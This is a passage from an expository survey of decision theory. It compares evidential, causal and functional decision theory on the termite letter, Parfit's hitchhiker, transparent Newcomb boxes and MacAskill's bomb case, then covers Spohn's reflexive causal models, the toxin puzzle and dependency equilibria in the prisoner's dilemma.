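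Philosophers still dispute how widely Eells's idea applies. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, reports arguments that it fails to reconcile EDT with CDT. Khan also describes a newer model of deliberation, by Simon Huttegger, in which the two theories give the same advice. If that model applies to Newcomb's problem, an evidentialist would take both boxes and should expect to miss the million.

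FDT's supporters also have trouble distinguishing lesions from predictors. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill (2019) imagines a lesion that inclines people to one-box and also, by a separate route, puts the money in box B. An FDT agent treats the link between one-boxing and the money as mere correlation and takes both boxes. Now suppose a person inspects the lesion, works out what it will lead the agent to do, and fills the box accordingly. FDT's supporters would presumably want the agent to one-box, although the only change is that the lesion now acts through another person. MacAskill thinks any point at which FDT's advice switches will be arbitrary, whereas an evidentialist gives the same advice in both cases.

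### The termite letter

Levinstein and Soares avoid the smoking lesion in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, partly because of the tickle defence, and instead use a case that Soares and Fallenstein devised in 2015. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and drafts a letter asking her for $1,000. In the letter, he explains that he sends it only if exactly one of these is true: her house has termites, or she will pay on receiving the letter. Assume that he predicts perfectly and that the chance of termites is 1%.

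When the letter arrives, an evidentialist homeowner reasons that if she pays, the house must be free of termites and she loses $1,000, whereas if she refuses, it must have termites and she loses $1,000,000. So she pays. Examining her desires does not help her, because the predictor's rule connects the termites to what she does rather than what she wants. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that she pays even with perfect self-knowledge.

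An FDT agent refuses. The output of her function determines whether the predictor sends the letter, but it has no bearing on the insects. She compares two ways of responding over all the situations that might arise:

| | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pays if the letter comes** | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 | $10,990 |
| **Refuses if the letter comes** | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing | $10,000 |

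Paying costs 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990 on average, and refusing costs 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. Termites are equally common among payers and refusers. A payer spends an extra $990 on average, and in return the letter is good news whenever she gets it. (The formula that Levinstein and Soares give charges a payer $1,000 even if no letter comes, which would raise her average loss to $11,000. The ranking is the same.)

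A CDT agent also refuses, because paying cannot change whether the house has termites. But she and the FDT agent disagree about what would have happened if they had paid when the house does have termites. The CDT agent thinks she would still have received the letter and the predictor would have been wrong. The FDT agent thinks that if she had been going to pay, the predictor would not have sent the letter.

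Philosophers call the case "XOR Blackmail", after the logical term for "exactly one of two". Yudkowsky objects to the name in *termite dilemma*, an entry on the website LessWrong, because this is not what people normally mean by blackmail. The predictor profits only from the homeowner's wish for good news. He did not bring the termites and makes no threat.

An evidentialist can defend paying as Ahmed defended the bettor in Arntzenius's baseball example, by comparing people who have the same evidence. Among homeowners who receive the letter, everyone who pays loses $1,000 and everyone who refuses loses $1,000,000. FDT's supporters reply by counting all homeowners, including those who never hear from the predictor. Both comparisons are correct, but it should trouble the evidentialist that the day before the letter came, she too would have used the larger group and hoped to be someone who refuses.

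Isaacs and Levinstein think the letter supports Lewis's charge that evidentialists behave like ostriches, but they offer a case that needs no exotic predictor. Kidnappers toss a fair coin and will torture John if it lands tails. A light flashes in each of two rounds. If the coin landed tails, the light is red 90% of the time and green 10% of the time. If it landed heads, the odds are reversed. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to guarantee a red light in any later round. The kidnappers then erase his memory of the round. He is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red.

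If John does not pay, he is 90% sure, given the red light, that he will be tortured. If he pays, he may already be in the second round, where the light is red only because he paid in the first. The red light is then weaker evidence of torture, and the probability falls to about 87%. (These figures are for a version in which the two flashes differ in brightness, which avoids a dispute about how to reason after memory loss.) John, as an evidentialist, pays because paying lowers this probability. An FDT agent keeps the dollar, because the coin does not depend on her decision function. Payers and non-payers are tortured equally often, so Ahmed's argument from wealth against CDT now counts against EDT.

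In his 2021 book, Ahmed distinguishes several meanings of the charge of acting like an ostrich. He would reserve it for a theory that recommends manipulating one's beliefs directly, for example by taking a pill that makes everything seem fine, and EDT does not recommend that. Isaacs and Levinstein don't want to argue over the definition. They object that John spends money on better news and gets nothing else for it, which seems a fair objection whatever one calls it.

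### Parfit's hitchhiker and the transparent boxes

In a case that Yudkowsky and Soares take from the philosopher Derek Parfit, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine there and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the bargain but detects lies with 99% accuracy. For the agent, being left to die would be as bad as losing $1,000,000. If the driver believes her and they reach the city, should she pay?

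Once she is safe, an evidentialist refuses to pay the driver. She already knows that she is safe, so if she learned that she was about to pay, she would learn only that she was about to be $1,000 poorer. A CDT agent also refuses, since paying now causes nothing good. But in the desert, either of them can foresee that she will not pay, so she cannot honestly promise to, and the driver nearly always leaves her there.

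An FDT agent pays. If her function returns "pay" on arrival, the driver rescues her 99% of the time, so she loses 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990 on average. If it returns "refuse", the driver leaves her behind 99% of the time, so she loses $990,000 on average. She uses these figures even when she is already at the cash machine.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this is the same problem as Newcomb's with both boxes transparent. The driver rescues the agent if she expects to be paid $1,000 afterwards, and the predictor fills box B if he expects the agent to leave $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. An agent who keeps the $1,000 in the city also takes both boxes, while the FDT agent gives up the $1,000 in both problems.

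Many people would pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the wording of the stories explains the difference, since one draws attention to a death in the desert and the other to a pile of money. They also mention that not paying the driver betrays someone who saved your life. If the agent values gratitude or keeping her word, those values belong in her utilities, and an evidentialist with such utilities may well pay. If she has no such values, she loses nothing by keeping the money, and the intuition that she should hand it over loses much of its support.

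### Deciding before or after seeing the evidence

In the last three cases, an evidentialist would agree with an FDT agent if she made her decision before she saw anything. The table gives the conditional expected value of each option at both points, using the probabilities above and a predictor who is 99% accurate with the transparent boxes:

| | After seeing the evidence | Before seeing the evidence |
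|---|---|---|
| **Termite letter: pay** | −$1,000 | −$10,990 |
| **Termite letter: refuse** | −$1,000,000 | −$10,000 |
| **Hitchhiker: pay** | −$1,000 | −$10,990 |
| **Hitchhiker: refuse** | $0 | −$990,000 |
| **Transparent boxes: take only B** | $1,000,000 | $990,010 |
| **Transparent boxes: take both** | $1,001,000 | $11,000 |

Every figure is a conditional expectation of the kind evidentialists use, and none requires information about causes. In the middle column, the agent updates by discarding the possibilities that her observation has ruled out. An evidentialist acts on these figures. In the right-hand column, the agent keeps all the possibilities and asks which response to the observation does best on average, which gives FDT's answer in each case.

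Causation cannot explain the disagreement over the hitchhiker or the transparent boxes, because a CDT agent and an evidentialist make the same choice once they have seen the facts. The termite letter is less clear-cut, since a CDT agent refuses to pay even after reading it. An evidentialist could therefore reach FDT's answer there by adopting CDT's view of causes. She could also reach it by keeping her view of evidence but not updating on what she has seen, and only this second change also works in the other cases.

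### Committing in advance

An evidentialist who sees these problems coming can try to commit herself in advance. Before any letter arrives, she would sign a contract never to pay, because that saves her $990 on average. In the desert, she would sign a binding contract to pay the driver. Before looking at the boxes, she would also commit to taking only box B. Unlike a CDT agent, she would do this even if the predictor had already decided whether to fill box B, because her signature would be good evidence that he had filled it.

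The hitchhiker needs a way to bind herself, however, and she has none. A private resolution is not enough, because once she is safe in the city she will reconsider, and she will keep the money unless she values sticking to resolutions. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to commit to an act, it should also be rational to behave as though one had committed. They reason that an agent who acts as she would have wanted to bind herself to act needs neither foresight nor a way to make a binding contract. An evidentialist can reply that signing a contract and keeping to an unsigned one are different acts with different news value. That reply is consistent, but in the city the hitchhiker still regrets the reluctance to pay that she had wanted to be rid of in the desert.

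An evidentialist who cannot commit may pay to remain ignorant. Isaacs and Levinstein describe a Newcomb problem in which the experimenters will show the agent what is in box B unless she pays them $1. She knows that if she sees inside, she will take both boxes whatever is there, so the predictor will probably have left B empty. If she doesn't look, she will take one box and probably find the million. With a 99% accurate predictor, she expects $11,000 if she looks and $989,999 after the fee if she doesn't, so she pays. Isaacs and Levinstein consider this less damaging than John's dollar, because here the agent gains something by keeping her later self from choosing badly.

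Yudkowsky and Soares regard the evidentialist's avoidance of free information as a serious defect. Economists usually hold that a rational agent never expects free information to make her worse off, and an FDT agent has no reason to avoid it, because she takes one box whether or not she looks. Ahmed and Bernhard Salow reply in *Don't look now* (2017) that the principle "look before you leap", which philosophers know as Good's Theorem, may be false. They think you should instead make your act depend on the answer to a question, and that looking is rational only when it is a way of doing that. An evidentialist who would take both boxes whatever she saw would not make her act depend on the contents of B, so on this principle she has no reason to look.

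### Against FDT once the facts are known

An evidentialist can also object that an FDT agent sometimes knowingly accepts a loss. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer whose program will publish a secret, at a cost of $1,000,000 to the agent, unless the agent sends $1,000 within a day. The blackmailer starts the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay. An evidentialist pays if she learns that the program is running. An FDT agent refuses even then, so the blackmailer usually doesn't start the program.

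Now suppose the blackmailer wrongly expects payment with probability 0.0009. Refusing then costs an average of 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900, while always paying costs $1,000. An FDT agent therefore refuses, even when she has received the demand and knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake. She loses $1,000,000 when she could have paid $1,000, because refusing costs $100 less on average, and that average includes situations she knows she is not in.

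MacAskill makes the same objection with higher stakes. An agent faces two open boxes and must take one. She can see a bomb in the left box that will burn her to death if she takes it, while the right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, put the bomb there because he expected her to take the right box. She is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her again. On MacAskill's reading, an FDT agent takes the left box, because if her decision function told her to take it, there would almost certainly be no bomb. As a policy, taking the left box has the higher expected monetary value unless she values her life at more than $100 trillion trillion.

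An evidentialist and a CDT agent both pay the $100. MacAskill, who prefers a form of CDT, proposes a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain of each option's payoff should choose the option with the highest one. Evidentialists satisfy it in all these cases because they base their calculations on what they know. An evidentialist can grant that it would have been good to be the sort of person who takes the left box, and still deny that this is a reason to take it now.

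Abram Demski, who was among the researchers working on theories like FDT, replied that the decision problem includes how agents come to face it. Because the predictor errs only once in a trillion trillion cases, almost every left-taker faces a harmless box, and Demski evaluates the policy of taking left by the probabilities that applied before the agent looked. MacAskill does not find that standard compelling, and an evidentialist has no reason to adopt it, since it requires her to set aside what she has learned.

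Another commenter on MacAskill's essay pointed out that the story doesn't say what the agent saw in the predictor's simulation. If the simulated agent saw an empty left box, the real agent can take the left box when it is empty and the right box when the left one holds a bomb, and a theory that ranks policies recommends doing so. Such a theory recommends taking the left box despite the bomb only if the simulated agent also saw a bomb. In that case, an agent who sees the bomb cannot be sure that she is the real one, so MacAskill's principle, which applies only under certainty, does not apply to her.

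## Spohn's causal models that include the agent's own decision

Wolfgang Spohn, a philosopher at the University of Konstanz, gives the same answer to Newcomb's problem as FDT's supporters while remaining a causal theorist. He was "an ardent two-boxer" for decades after working out his own version of causal decision theory (CDT) in 1976. He accepted the usual excuse that the predictor rewards irrational people, but it eventually came to sound self-pitying to him. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (*Synthese*, 2012), he argues that causal theorists should take one box.

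Spohn arrives at one-boxing by changing the causal model, not by giving weight to correlations as an evidentialist would. The usual causal graph of Newcomb's problem contains the agent's act but not the decision that produces it. Spohn adds the decision as a separate event with its own causes and effects. If the prediction is one of those effects, an agent who considers only causal effects has a reason to decide to take one box.

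### The toxin puzzle

Spohn thinks his idea is easier to grasp in the toxin puzzle, which the philosopher Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A scientist offers a woman $10,000 if, by midnight, she intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make her feel awful for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A device called a cerebroscope reads her intentions, and the reward depends only on its reading, so she need not drink. She would gladly put up with a few hours of sickness for $10,000. But by noon the reading will be over, and drinking will only make her sick. She can foresee this, so she seems unable to really intend to drink, and pretending won't fool the device.

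An ordinary causal graph of the story has an arrow from drinking to sickness and another from the cerebroscope's reading to the reward. Drinking has no influence on the reading, so a CDT agent does not drink. Spohn points out that this graph omits the intention, which is what the scientist is paying for. He adds it as a "decision node", which stands for the whole state of mind, including beliefs and desires, in which the agent settles on an act.

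The node's position depends on when she decides. If she decides at noon, her decision causes only the drinking, and she should decide against it. If she decides before midnight, her decision causes both the reading and the drinking. Deciding to drink then brings her $10,000 and a few hours of sickness, while deciding not to drink brings her neither. So she decides to drink, and at noon she drinks without reconsidering.

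This last step depends on a strict notion of decision, in which being decided includes refusing to reconsider. Spohn allows that an observer may see someone decide the same question twice, as when a woman honestly promises to marry a man and two weeks later changes her mind for good reasons. But she can't plan for this herself, because someone who expects to decide again tomorrow has not decided today. The agent therefore cannot collect the reward by deciding tonight to drink and planning to change her mind at noon. A sceptic will say that at noon she still has nothing to gain from drinking. On Spohn's view, a person who would act on that thought had never decided to drink, and a reliable cerebroscope would have detected this.

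### Four graphs of Newcomb's problem

Spohn draws Newcomb's problem in the same way. The ordinary graph has one arrow from the agent's act to her payoff and another from the prediction to her payoff. No arrow connects the act with the prediction, so a CDT agent takes both boxes.

The ordinary graph doesn't explain why the predictor is so often right. Eells, who developed the tickle defence, tried to explain it with Hans Reichenbach's principle that two correlated events have a common cause if neither causes the other. An infection, for example, causes both fever and coughing. Eells therefore assumed that some unknown earlier factor influences both the prediction and the agent's decision, and that the decision causes her act. He still recommended two-boxing, because the factor can affect her act only through a decision that she is aware of, and once she knows her decision, her act gives her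 no further evidence about the prediction.

Spohn drops the unknown factor and suggests that the decision itself could be the common cause, an idea he calls "shamefully simple". In his graph, arrows run from the decision to both the act and the prediction. Deciding on one box makes it likely that the predictor will foresee one-boxing, so the agent should decide on one box and then take it.

The remaining graph contains the act, the prediction and the payoff but not the decision. It has an arrow from the act to the prediction, as if choosing one box could cause the earlier prediction. Spohn rejects backward causation as absurd. He calls the arrow a "shadow arrow", which appears when the graph omits the decision that caused both events.

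| Graph | Arrows besides those to the payoff | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary** | None | Both boxes |
| **Eells's** | Unknown factor → decision; unknown factor → prediction; decision → act | Both boxes |
| **Decision as common cause** | Decision → act; decision → prediction | One box |
| **Decision left out** | Act → prediction | One box |

Removing the decision and the unknown factor turns Eells's graph into the ordinary one and Spohn's into the one with the shadow arrow. To decide how many boxes to take, a causal theorist must therefore ask whether her decision influenced the predictor or something earlier influenced them both.

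### Three stories about smoking

Spohn tests this with three versions of the smoking story. In the true version, smoking causes lung cancer, so a person who wants to avoid cancer should not smoke. In the philosophers' version, smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. This version matches Eells's graph, and Spohn agrees with other causal theorists that a person with the desire may as well smoke.

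In Spohn's own version, the desire to smoke causes cancer by a route that does not involve smoking. This matches the graph with the decision as common cause. He concludes that a rational person will neither smoke nor have the desire to.

An evidentialist who could not detect her own desire would refrain in all three cases, so the gene story separates Spohn from such an evidentialist. His own version is less convincing, because people don't usually choose their desires. Spohn concedes this in an undated talk, *Foundations of Decision Theory and Free Will*, where he says that we do not pick desires as we pick meals from a menu. If a person already has the harmful desire and cannot get rid of it, abstaining does her no good. The story supports Spohn's conclusion only if she can still settle the harmful state of mind by deliberating, as the woman in the toxin puzzle settles her intention.

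### How the decision drops out of the graph

Spohn's whole argument depends on the shadow arrow, so he spends most of his paper deriving it. He starts from Bayesian nets, which combine a causal graph with probabilities. In such a net, once a variable's direct causes are known, only learning about its effects can further change its probability. The probability of any complete course of events can therefore be found by multiplying together the probability of each variable's value given the values of its direct causes.

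Spohn has held since the 1970s that a model of a decision should contain no probabilities for the acts under consideration. His main reason is that an agent ranks her options by what each would bring, and how likely she is to choose an option does not affect the ranking. Once she has found the best option, she can predict that she will take it, but that prediction follows from her decision and does not help her make it.

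An act without a probability cannot have causes in the model, since causes would give it probabilities. The model therefore drops the arrows into the act, along with the act's factor in the product. Pearl's "do" operation makes the same change. In the ordinary Newcomb graph, the probability of a full box is then the same for both acts, so two-boxing has the higher expected utility.

Spohn then qualifies the principle. People can predict many of their own future acts, such as brushing their teeth tonight. They also plan to act on what they learn, but they can make their acts depend only on their own state of mind, which changes as they learn things. In Spohn's example, a man has lost his glasses. His best plan would be to look in the office if they are in the office and in the fridge if they are in the fridge, but he can't follow it because he doesn't know where they are. Predictions and plans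 both concern the situations in which an agent will decide, so Spohn includes those situations in the model as decision nodes. He calls such models reflexive because the agent reflects on her own deciding.

In a reflexive decision model, every act has exactly one direct cause, which is a decision. A decision may cause several acts and may also have effects that do not pass through any act. Spohn says that his "entire argument stands and falls with this possibility". He adds a self-knowledge condition, which he takes from Eells: at the moment of deciding, the agent is certain which decision situation she is in. To choose an act, she uses a simpler model, which she obtains by removing her present decision from the reflexive one. Spohn calls the procedure truncated reduction:

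1. Delete the decision node.
2. Draw arrows from each of the decision's causes to each of its effects.
3. Draw an arrow from the act to every other effect of the decision, even if that effect happened earlier.
4. Delete all arrows that lead into the act.

In Eells's graph, the unknown factor is the decision's only cause and the act is its only effect. The fourth step removes the arrow from that factor to the act, so nothing connects the act with the prediction, and the agent takes both boxes. In Spohn's graph, the decision also causes the prediction, so the third step adds an arrow from act to prediction. With a 99% accurate predictor, the agent then expects $990,000 from one box and $11,000 from both, the same figures that an evidentialist and an FDT agent use.

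The third step is the contentious one. When Spohn removes a common cause from an ordinary causal graph, he connects its two effects with an arrow from the earlier to the later. Here the arrow would run from the prediction to the act. The fourth step would delete it, and the agent would then take both boxes.

Spohn justifies the reversed arrow by arguing that it should not matter when an effect occurs. Suppose the predictor studies the agent's decision before she acts but fills the box five minutes after she has chosen. The act still has no influence on the contents, yet the arrow now runs forward in time from act to prediction and survives the fourth step. It would be odd if the right choice depended on when the predictor filled the box. Spohn therefore draws the arrow from the act whether the effect comes early or late.

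A two-boxer could also treat them alike by deleting the arrow in both cases. Spohn rejects this because it would discard the information that the act and the prediction share a cause. He is right that this information is lost, but a two-boxer thinks an agent who can only choose an act should ignore it. The two sides disagree about whether the agent is settling her decision or only her act, and the choice between these rules depends on the answer.

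Eells's argument from self-knowledge raises a related puzzle. If the agent is certain which decision she is making, her act gives her no further information about the prediction, whether or not her decision caused it. Spohn excludes this certainty, and everything that follows from it, from the simpler model, on the grounds that it does not help determine which act is best. That seems reasonable, since an agent who treats her decision as a known fact has nothing left to decide.

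The result also depends on which variables the agent includes in her graph. Suppose she decides before the prediction is made and, as Eells thought, an unknown factor influences both the decision and the prediction. If she leaves this factor out, Spohn's rules for removing a common cause give her an arrow from her decision to the prediction, and she takes one box. If she includes it, she takes both boxes. Spohn accepts that causal claims are relative to the variables considered, but an agent who wants advice about the boxes needs some assurance that her graph is complete enough.

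### Was the agent committed all along?

In the toxin puzzle, the scientist asks the agent to decide early, but in Newcomb's problem the agent seems to decide in front of the boxes, after the prediction has been made. A decision made then cannot cause the prediction.

Spohn replies that this is the misleading part of the story. The agent may begin to deliberate only when she sees the boxes, but she may have been committed to one-boxing for years and discover this by deliberating. The predictor can detect the commitment by observing her consistent rationality. Spohn compares such commitments to beliefs people hold without having thought about them. Most people have never asked themselves whether there are polar bears in Africa, yet their answer was fixed long ago.

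He admits that being committed without ever having reflected sounds strange, and he calls it the only weak part of his account. The comparison with beliefs helps somewhat. Someone's general knowledge settles her answer about polar bears, and her general way of reasoning might likewise settle her answer to a problem she has not yet met. But a settled disposition to decide is not obviously a decision. A causal theorist could treat it, like Eells's unknown factor, as an earlier state that separately influences the prediction and the later decision. She would then take both boxes.

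Saying that the agent is committed to one-boxing "simply by being rational" may also seem circular, since philosophers disagree about whether one-boxing is rational. Spohn can answer that one-boxing is rational given his graph. If rational people were committed to two-boxing, their commitment would cause the predictor to leave the box empty, and they would have done better with a commitment to one-boxing. This answer works if the graph is correct, which requires that the commitment already existed when the predictor looked.

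Most followers of CDT would accept the rest. As Yudkowsky argued with his thought experiment about binding commitments, a CDT agent would commit to one box before the predictor makes his prediction. They disagree with Spohn about whether an agent who made no such commitment should take one box. His treatment of the toxin puzzle suggests that she should not. A woman who is still undecided at noon should not drink the toxin, and by the same reasoning someone who really is undecided in front of the boxes should take both. Spohn's conclusion that causal theorists should one-box is then advice about what sort of commitment to have, and someone already facing the boxes without that commitment can't use it.

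Some critics doubt that people can bind themselves in this way. They say that the real decision always takes place in the present, and that an earlier resolution is only a suggestion to one's later self. Spohn disagrees, pointing out that people go to bed with a plan and carry it out the next morning, and choose their holidays months in advance. These examples show that people often act on old decisions without reopening them, but not that they can do so when reopening the decision would plainly benefit them, as in the toxin puzzle.

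Another complaint is that Spohn has abandoned CDT and kept its name. He answers that two-boxing can't define CDT, since Eells two-boxed and still counts as an evidentialist. He also points out that every arrow in his reflexive graph stands for ordinary causation, and that he does not advise people with the smoking gene to abstain. This defence is fair for the reflexive graph. The simpler graph is harder to defend as causal, because an agent who uses it treats her act as a sign of something it does not cause. In his talk on free will, Spohn says that under his principles, an act can be evidence only for its causal consequences, and that this makes his theory causal. Taken literally, that rules out the shadow arrow, unless he counts the prediction as a consequence of the act in some extended sense.

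### Acts as interventions

In 1994, Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour had offered a different way to reconcile causal and evidential decision theorists. In *Conditioning and Intervening*, they argue that much of the debate is misplaced. Both sides can use the evidentialist's formula, but they disagree about what the act is. Causal theorists think that an agent who decides is intervening from outside the system of causes under study, and evidentialists think that she is not.

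Schwarz explains the idea with an experiment in which subjects take a product because researchers pay them to. People normally take it out of concern for their health, so those who take it tend to be healthier in other ways. The payment is an intervention that breaks this link, because it doesn't depend on how much the subjects care about their health.

In Newcomb's problem, the proposal supports either answer, depending on how the agent understands her choice. If she thinks it results from the predisposition that the predictor studied, she should treat one-boxing as evidence of a full box, so she takes one. If she thinks she is intervening, she should regard her choice as independent of that predisposition and so as no evidence about the box, and she takes both. Meek and Glymour do not say which agent is right. That depends on how human decisions come about, which principles of rational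 choice alone cannot settle.

Stern (2019), in *Decision and Intervention*, adopts this framework but argues that even Meek and Glymour's advice does not go far enough. One difficulty is that their proposal gives a clear answer only when the agent is sure whether her choice is an intervention, and she may not be. One of Meek and Glymour's conclusions was that philosophers should understand CDT in terms of interventions. Hitchcock, in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, revisits their proposal and extends the analysis to more exotic decision problems.

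Spohn says that the account he published in German in the 1970s, which other philosophers neglected, is very close to Meek and Glymour's. His 2012 paper adds a possibility that Meek and Glymour do not list. His agent treats her act as an intervention, with no causes of its own, and still takes one box, because she keeps track of what else her decision has caused. Like FDT's supporters, Spohn in effect intervenes on something other than the act. He intervenes on an event in the agent's mind, while they intervene on the output of a mathematical function.

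### Spohn's work since 2020

Spohn had already applied reflexive models to both puzzles in 2003, in a paper written mainly to explain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. According to the LessWrong post *reflexive decision theory is an unsolved problem*, he has led a research project on reflexive decision theory and game theory since 2020. The German Research Foundation funds the project.

In his *Application for a Koselleck Projekt*, Spohn argues that decisions routinely have effects that do not pass through acts. Our states of mind affect inanimate nature almost entirely through what we do, but other people also respond to what we say, to our gestures and facial expressions, and to emotions we cannot hide. Spohn describes commitment as letting others see early on that one is determined. He bases his "dependency equilibria", solutions to games in which the players' choices may be correlated,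 on the same causal structure.

These examples make the toxin puzzle seem less fanciful, since friends and colleagues often notice what somebody has decided before she acts on it. They help less with Newcomb's problem, because a friend who sees a decision in somebody's face is responding to a decision that already exists, and critics doubt that such a decision exists before the agent has heard of the boxes.

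In his 2012 paper, Spohn said that nobody knew the right rule for agents who foresee several future decision situations, in which they may know less or want different things. He offered a rule in *Reflective choice* (2025). Economists usually recommend "sophisticated choice", in which an agent predicts what she will want later and picks the plan she now prefers among those she will actually carry out. Spohn thinks this treats one's future self too much like a stranger. Someone may welcome becoming a wine connoisseur but resist becoming an addict, and should plan differently in each case. His rule therefore takes into account how favourable the agent judges each change to be.

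The new rule doesn't affect his answers to Newcomb's problem and the toxin puzzle. Each has a single decision and a single act, so the standard rule of maximising conditional expected utility is enough after the truncated reduction. In the talk on free will, which covers this later work, he still calls CDT the correct theory and excludes probabilities for the acts at issue.

### A predictor with no causal link to the decision

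Spohn needs an ordinary causal path from the agent's decision to the prediction. FDT's supporters need only that the agent and the predictor compute the same function, or that the prediction otherwise depends on the output of the agent's function. A case that meets one requirement usually meets the other, because a predictor normally learns about an agent by observing her. However, only the FDT requirement is met in a case based on Yudkowsky and Soares's suggestion that two species might independently develop the same theory of rational choice.

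Suppose that people at the far end of the universe have done so. They work out what the theory recommends in Newcomb's problem, then put $1,000,000 in a box if it recommends taking one box and leave the box empty otherwise. They send the box into space, and it reaches an agent on Earth, who finds it beside a transparent box containing $1,000. Her decision has never influenced the senders, and no event has influenced both her decision and theirs. She is 99% confident that they used the same decision function as she does. If they used a different one, the box is full with probability q, whatever she does.

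An FDT agent compares what she would expect to receive if her function returned each answer. If it returns "one box", she expects 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × $1,000,000 = $990,000 + $10,000q. If it returns "both", she expects $1,000 + $10,000q. The first amount is $989,000 larger for every value of q, so she takes one box.

Under Spohn's rules, the graph of this case has an arrow from the agent's decision to her act and none from her decision to the senders' calculation. When the agent removes the decision from the graph, nothing connects her act with the contents of the box. She therefore uses the same probability that the box is full whichever act she considers, and takes both boxes for the extra $1,000. Spohn does not discuss this example, and both verdicts are inferences from his published rules.

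Spohn might reply that the case is impossible. He accepts Reichenbach's principle, which implies that if choices on Earth are correlated with boxes from the far end of the universe, something must have caused both. FDT's supporters can point to their example of independently built calculators, which give the same answers although no shared event explains why.

Another reply would be to count the shared function as a common cause. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), a paper on cooperation between distant agents who reason alike, contrasts Spohn's common causes, which come from earlier interaction, with a "logical dependency" between similar algorithms that may need no common cause. It adds that one could also treat the similarity as an abstract common cause. If Spohn replaced his decision node with the function, truncated reduction would connect the act with the contents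 of the box, and he would agree with FDT.

The change would be large. Spohn's variables stand for particular events at particular times, and he requires causes to come before their effects, but a mathematical function has no date. Yudkowsky and Soares use the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between a type and its tokens, such as a word and its printed copies. They say that a CDT agent intervenes on a token, her own act, while an FDT agent intervenes on the type. In these terms, Spohn's agent still intervenes on a token, though an earlier one.

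Because Spohn models only token decisions, he avoids the problem of counterpossibles. His agent supposes that she decided differently, which could have happened, whereas an FDT agent supposes that a function returned an output it could not have returned. But Spohn's answer depends on what the predictor observed and when. If the predictor scanned the agent's brain when she was a child and worked out what she would decide as an adult, an FDT agent takes one box, because the prediction depends on her decision function. Spohn's agent takes one box only if she was already committed as a child. Otherwise her childhood brain is an earlier cause of both the prediction and the decision, as in Eells's graph, and she takes both boxes.

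| Case | Spohn | FDT |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictor detects an existing decision** | One box | One box |
| **Predictor studies only what later causes the decision** | Both boxes | One box |
| **Predictor has no causal link but computes the same function** | Both boxes (inferred) | One box (inferred) |
| **Gene causes cancer and the desire to smoke** | Smokes | Smokes |

Timing should also matter to Spohn when both boxes are transparent, though this too is an inference from his rules. An agent who decided long ago to take only B, even if she saw it full, could have influenced the predictor with that decision. By Spohn's standard of being decided, she then leaves the $1,000 without reopening the question. An agent who decides only after seeing the money can no longer influence the predictor, so she takes both boxes. An FDT agent leaves the $1,000 even if she first thinks about the problem while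 looking at two full boxes.

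## Cooperation between players who expect to choose alike

Spohn applies the same way of thinking to games, in which every player has to predict the others while they predict her. In his main example, the prisoner's dilemma, a player gets 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Most game theorists hold that two rational players who meet once will both defect, although both would do better if they both cooperated. By the same reasoning, they should defect in every round if they play a known number of rounds. In *Dependency Equilibria* (2007), Spohn says he thinks this conclusion refutes the theory of rationality behind it, and he traces the fault to its treatment of the single game. He thought of his alternative in the early 1980s but put it aside because he doubted that it made sense.

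### Three kinds of equilibrium

A game is in equilibrium when no player has a reason to act differently, given what she believes about the others. Spohn's proposal changes the comparison a player makes to decide whether she has such a reason.

Call the players Ann and Bob. Let u(a, b) be Ann's payoff when she does a and Bob does b, let p(b) be the probability that Bob does b, and let p(b | a) be that probability given that Ann does a. Each condition below must hold for every act a that Ann might choose and every alternative a′, and a matching condition must hold for Bob:

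- Nash equilibrium: Σ p(b) · u(a, b) ≥ Σ p(b) · u(a′, b), where the two choices are independent
- Correlated equilibrium: Σ p(b | a) · u(a, b) ≥ Σ p(b | a) · u(a′, b)
- Dependency equilibrium: Σ p(b | a) · u(a, b) ≥ Σ p(b | a′) · u(a′, b)

The sums run over Bob's possible acts. In a Nash equilibrium, Ann's act gives her no evidence about Bob's, so she assigns his acts the same probabilities whichever act she considers.

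The game theorist Robert Aumann introduced correlated equilibrium in 1974. A traffic light is the usual illustration. Ann sees green and infers that Bob, on the crossing road, sees red and will stop. The light correlates their choices, but when Ann compares driving on with stopping, she assumes that Bob stops in both cases.

In a dependency equilibrium, when Ann considers an alternative act, she also changes her estimate of what Bob is doing. The right-hand side of the third condition differs from that of the second by a single prime, but with that change Ann compares her acts as an evidential decision theorist would.

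### Working through the prisoner's dilemma

Joint defection is the only Nash equilibrium and the only correlated equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma. If Ann assigns the same probabilities to Bob's acts whether she cooperates or defects, her expected payoff is exactly 1 higher from defecting, whatever those probabilities are.

Joint cooperation can be a dependency equilibrium, but checking this takes some care. If both players are certain to cooperate, the probability that Bob cooperates given that Ann defects is undefined, because she never defects. Spohn therefore starts with probabilities that give every combination of acts some small chance, and asks what each act is worth as those chances shrink to zero. Let e be a small positive number, and suppose the probabilities are these:

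| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 1 − e − 2e² | e² |
| **Ann defects** | e² | e |

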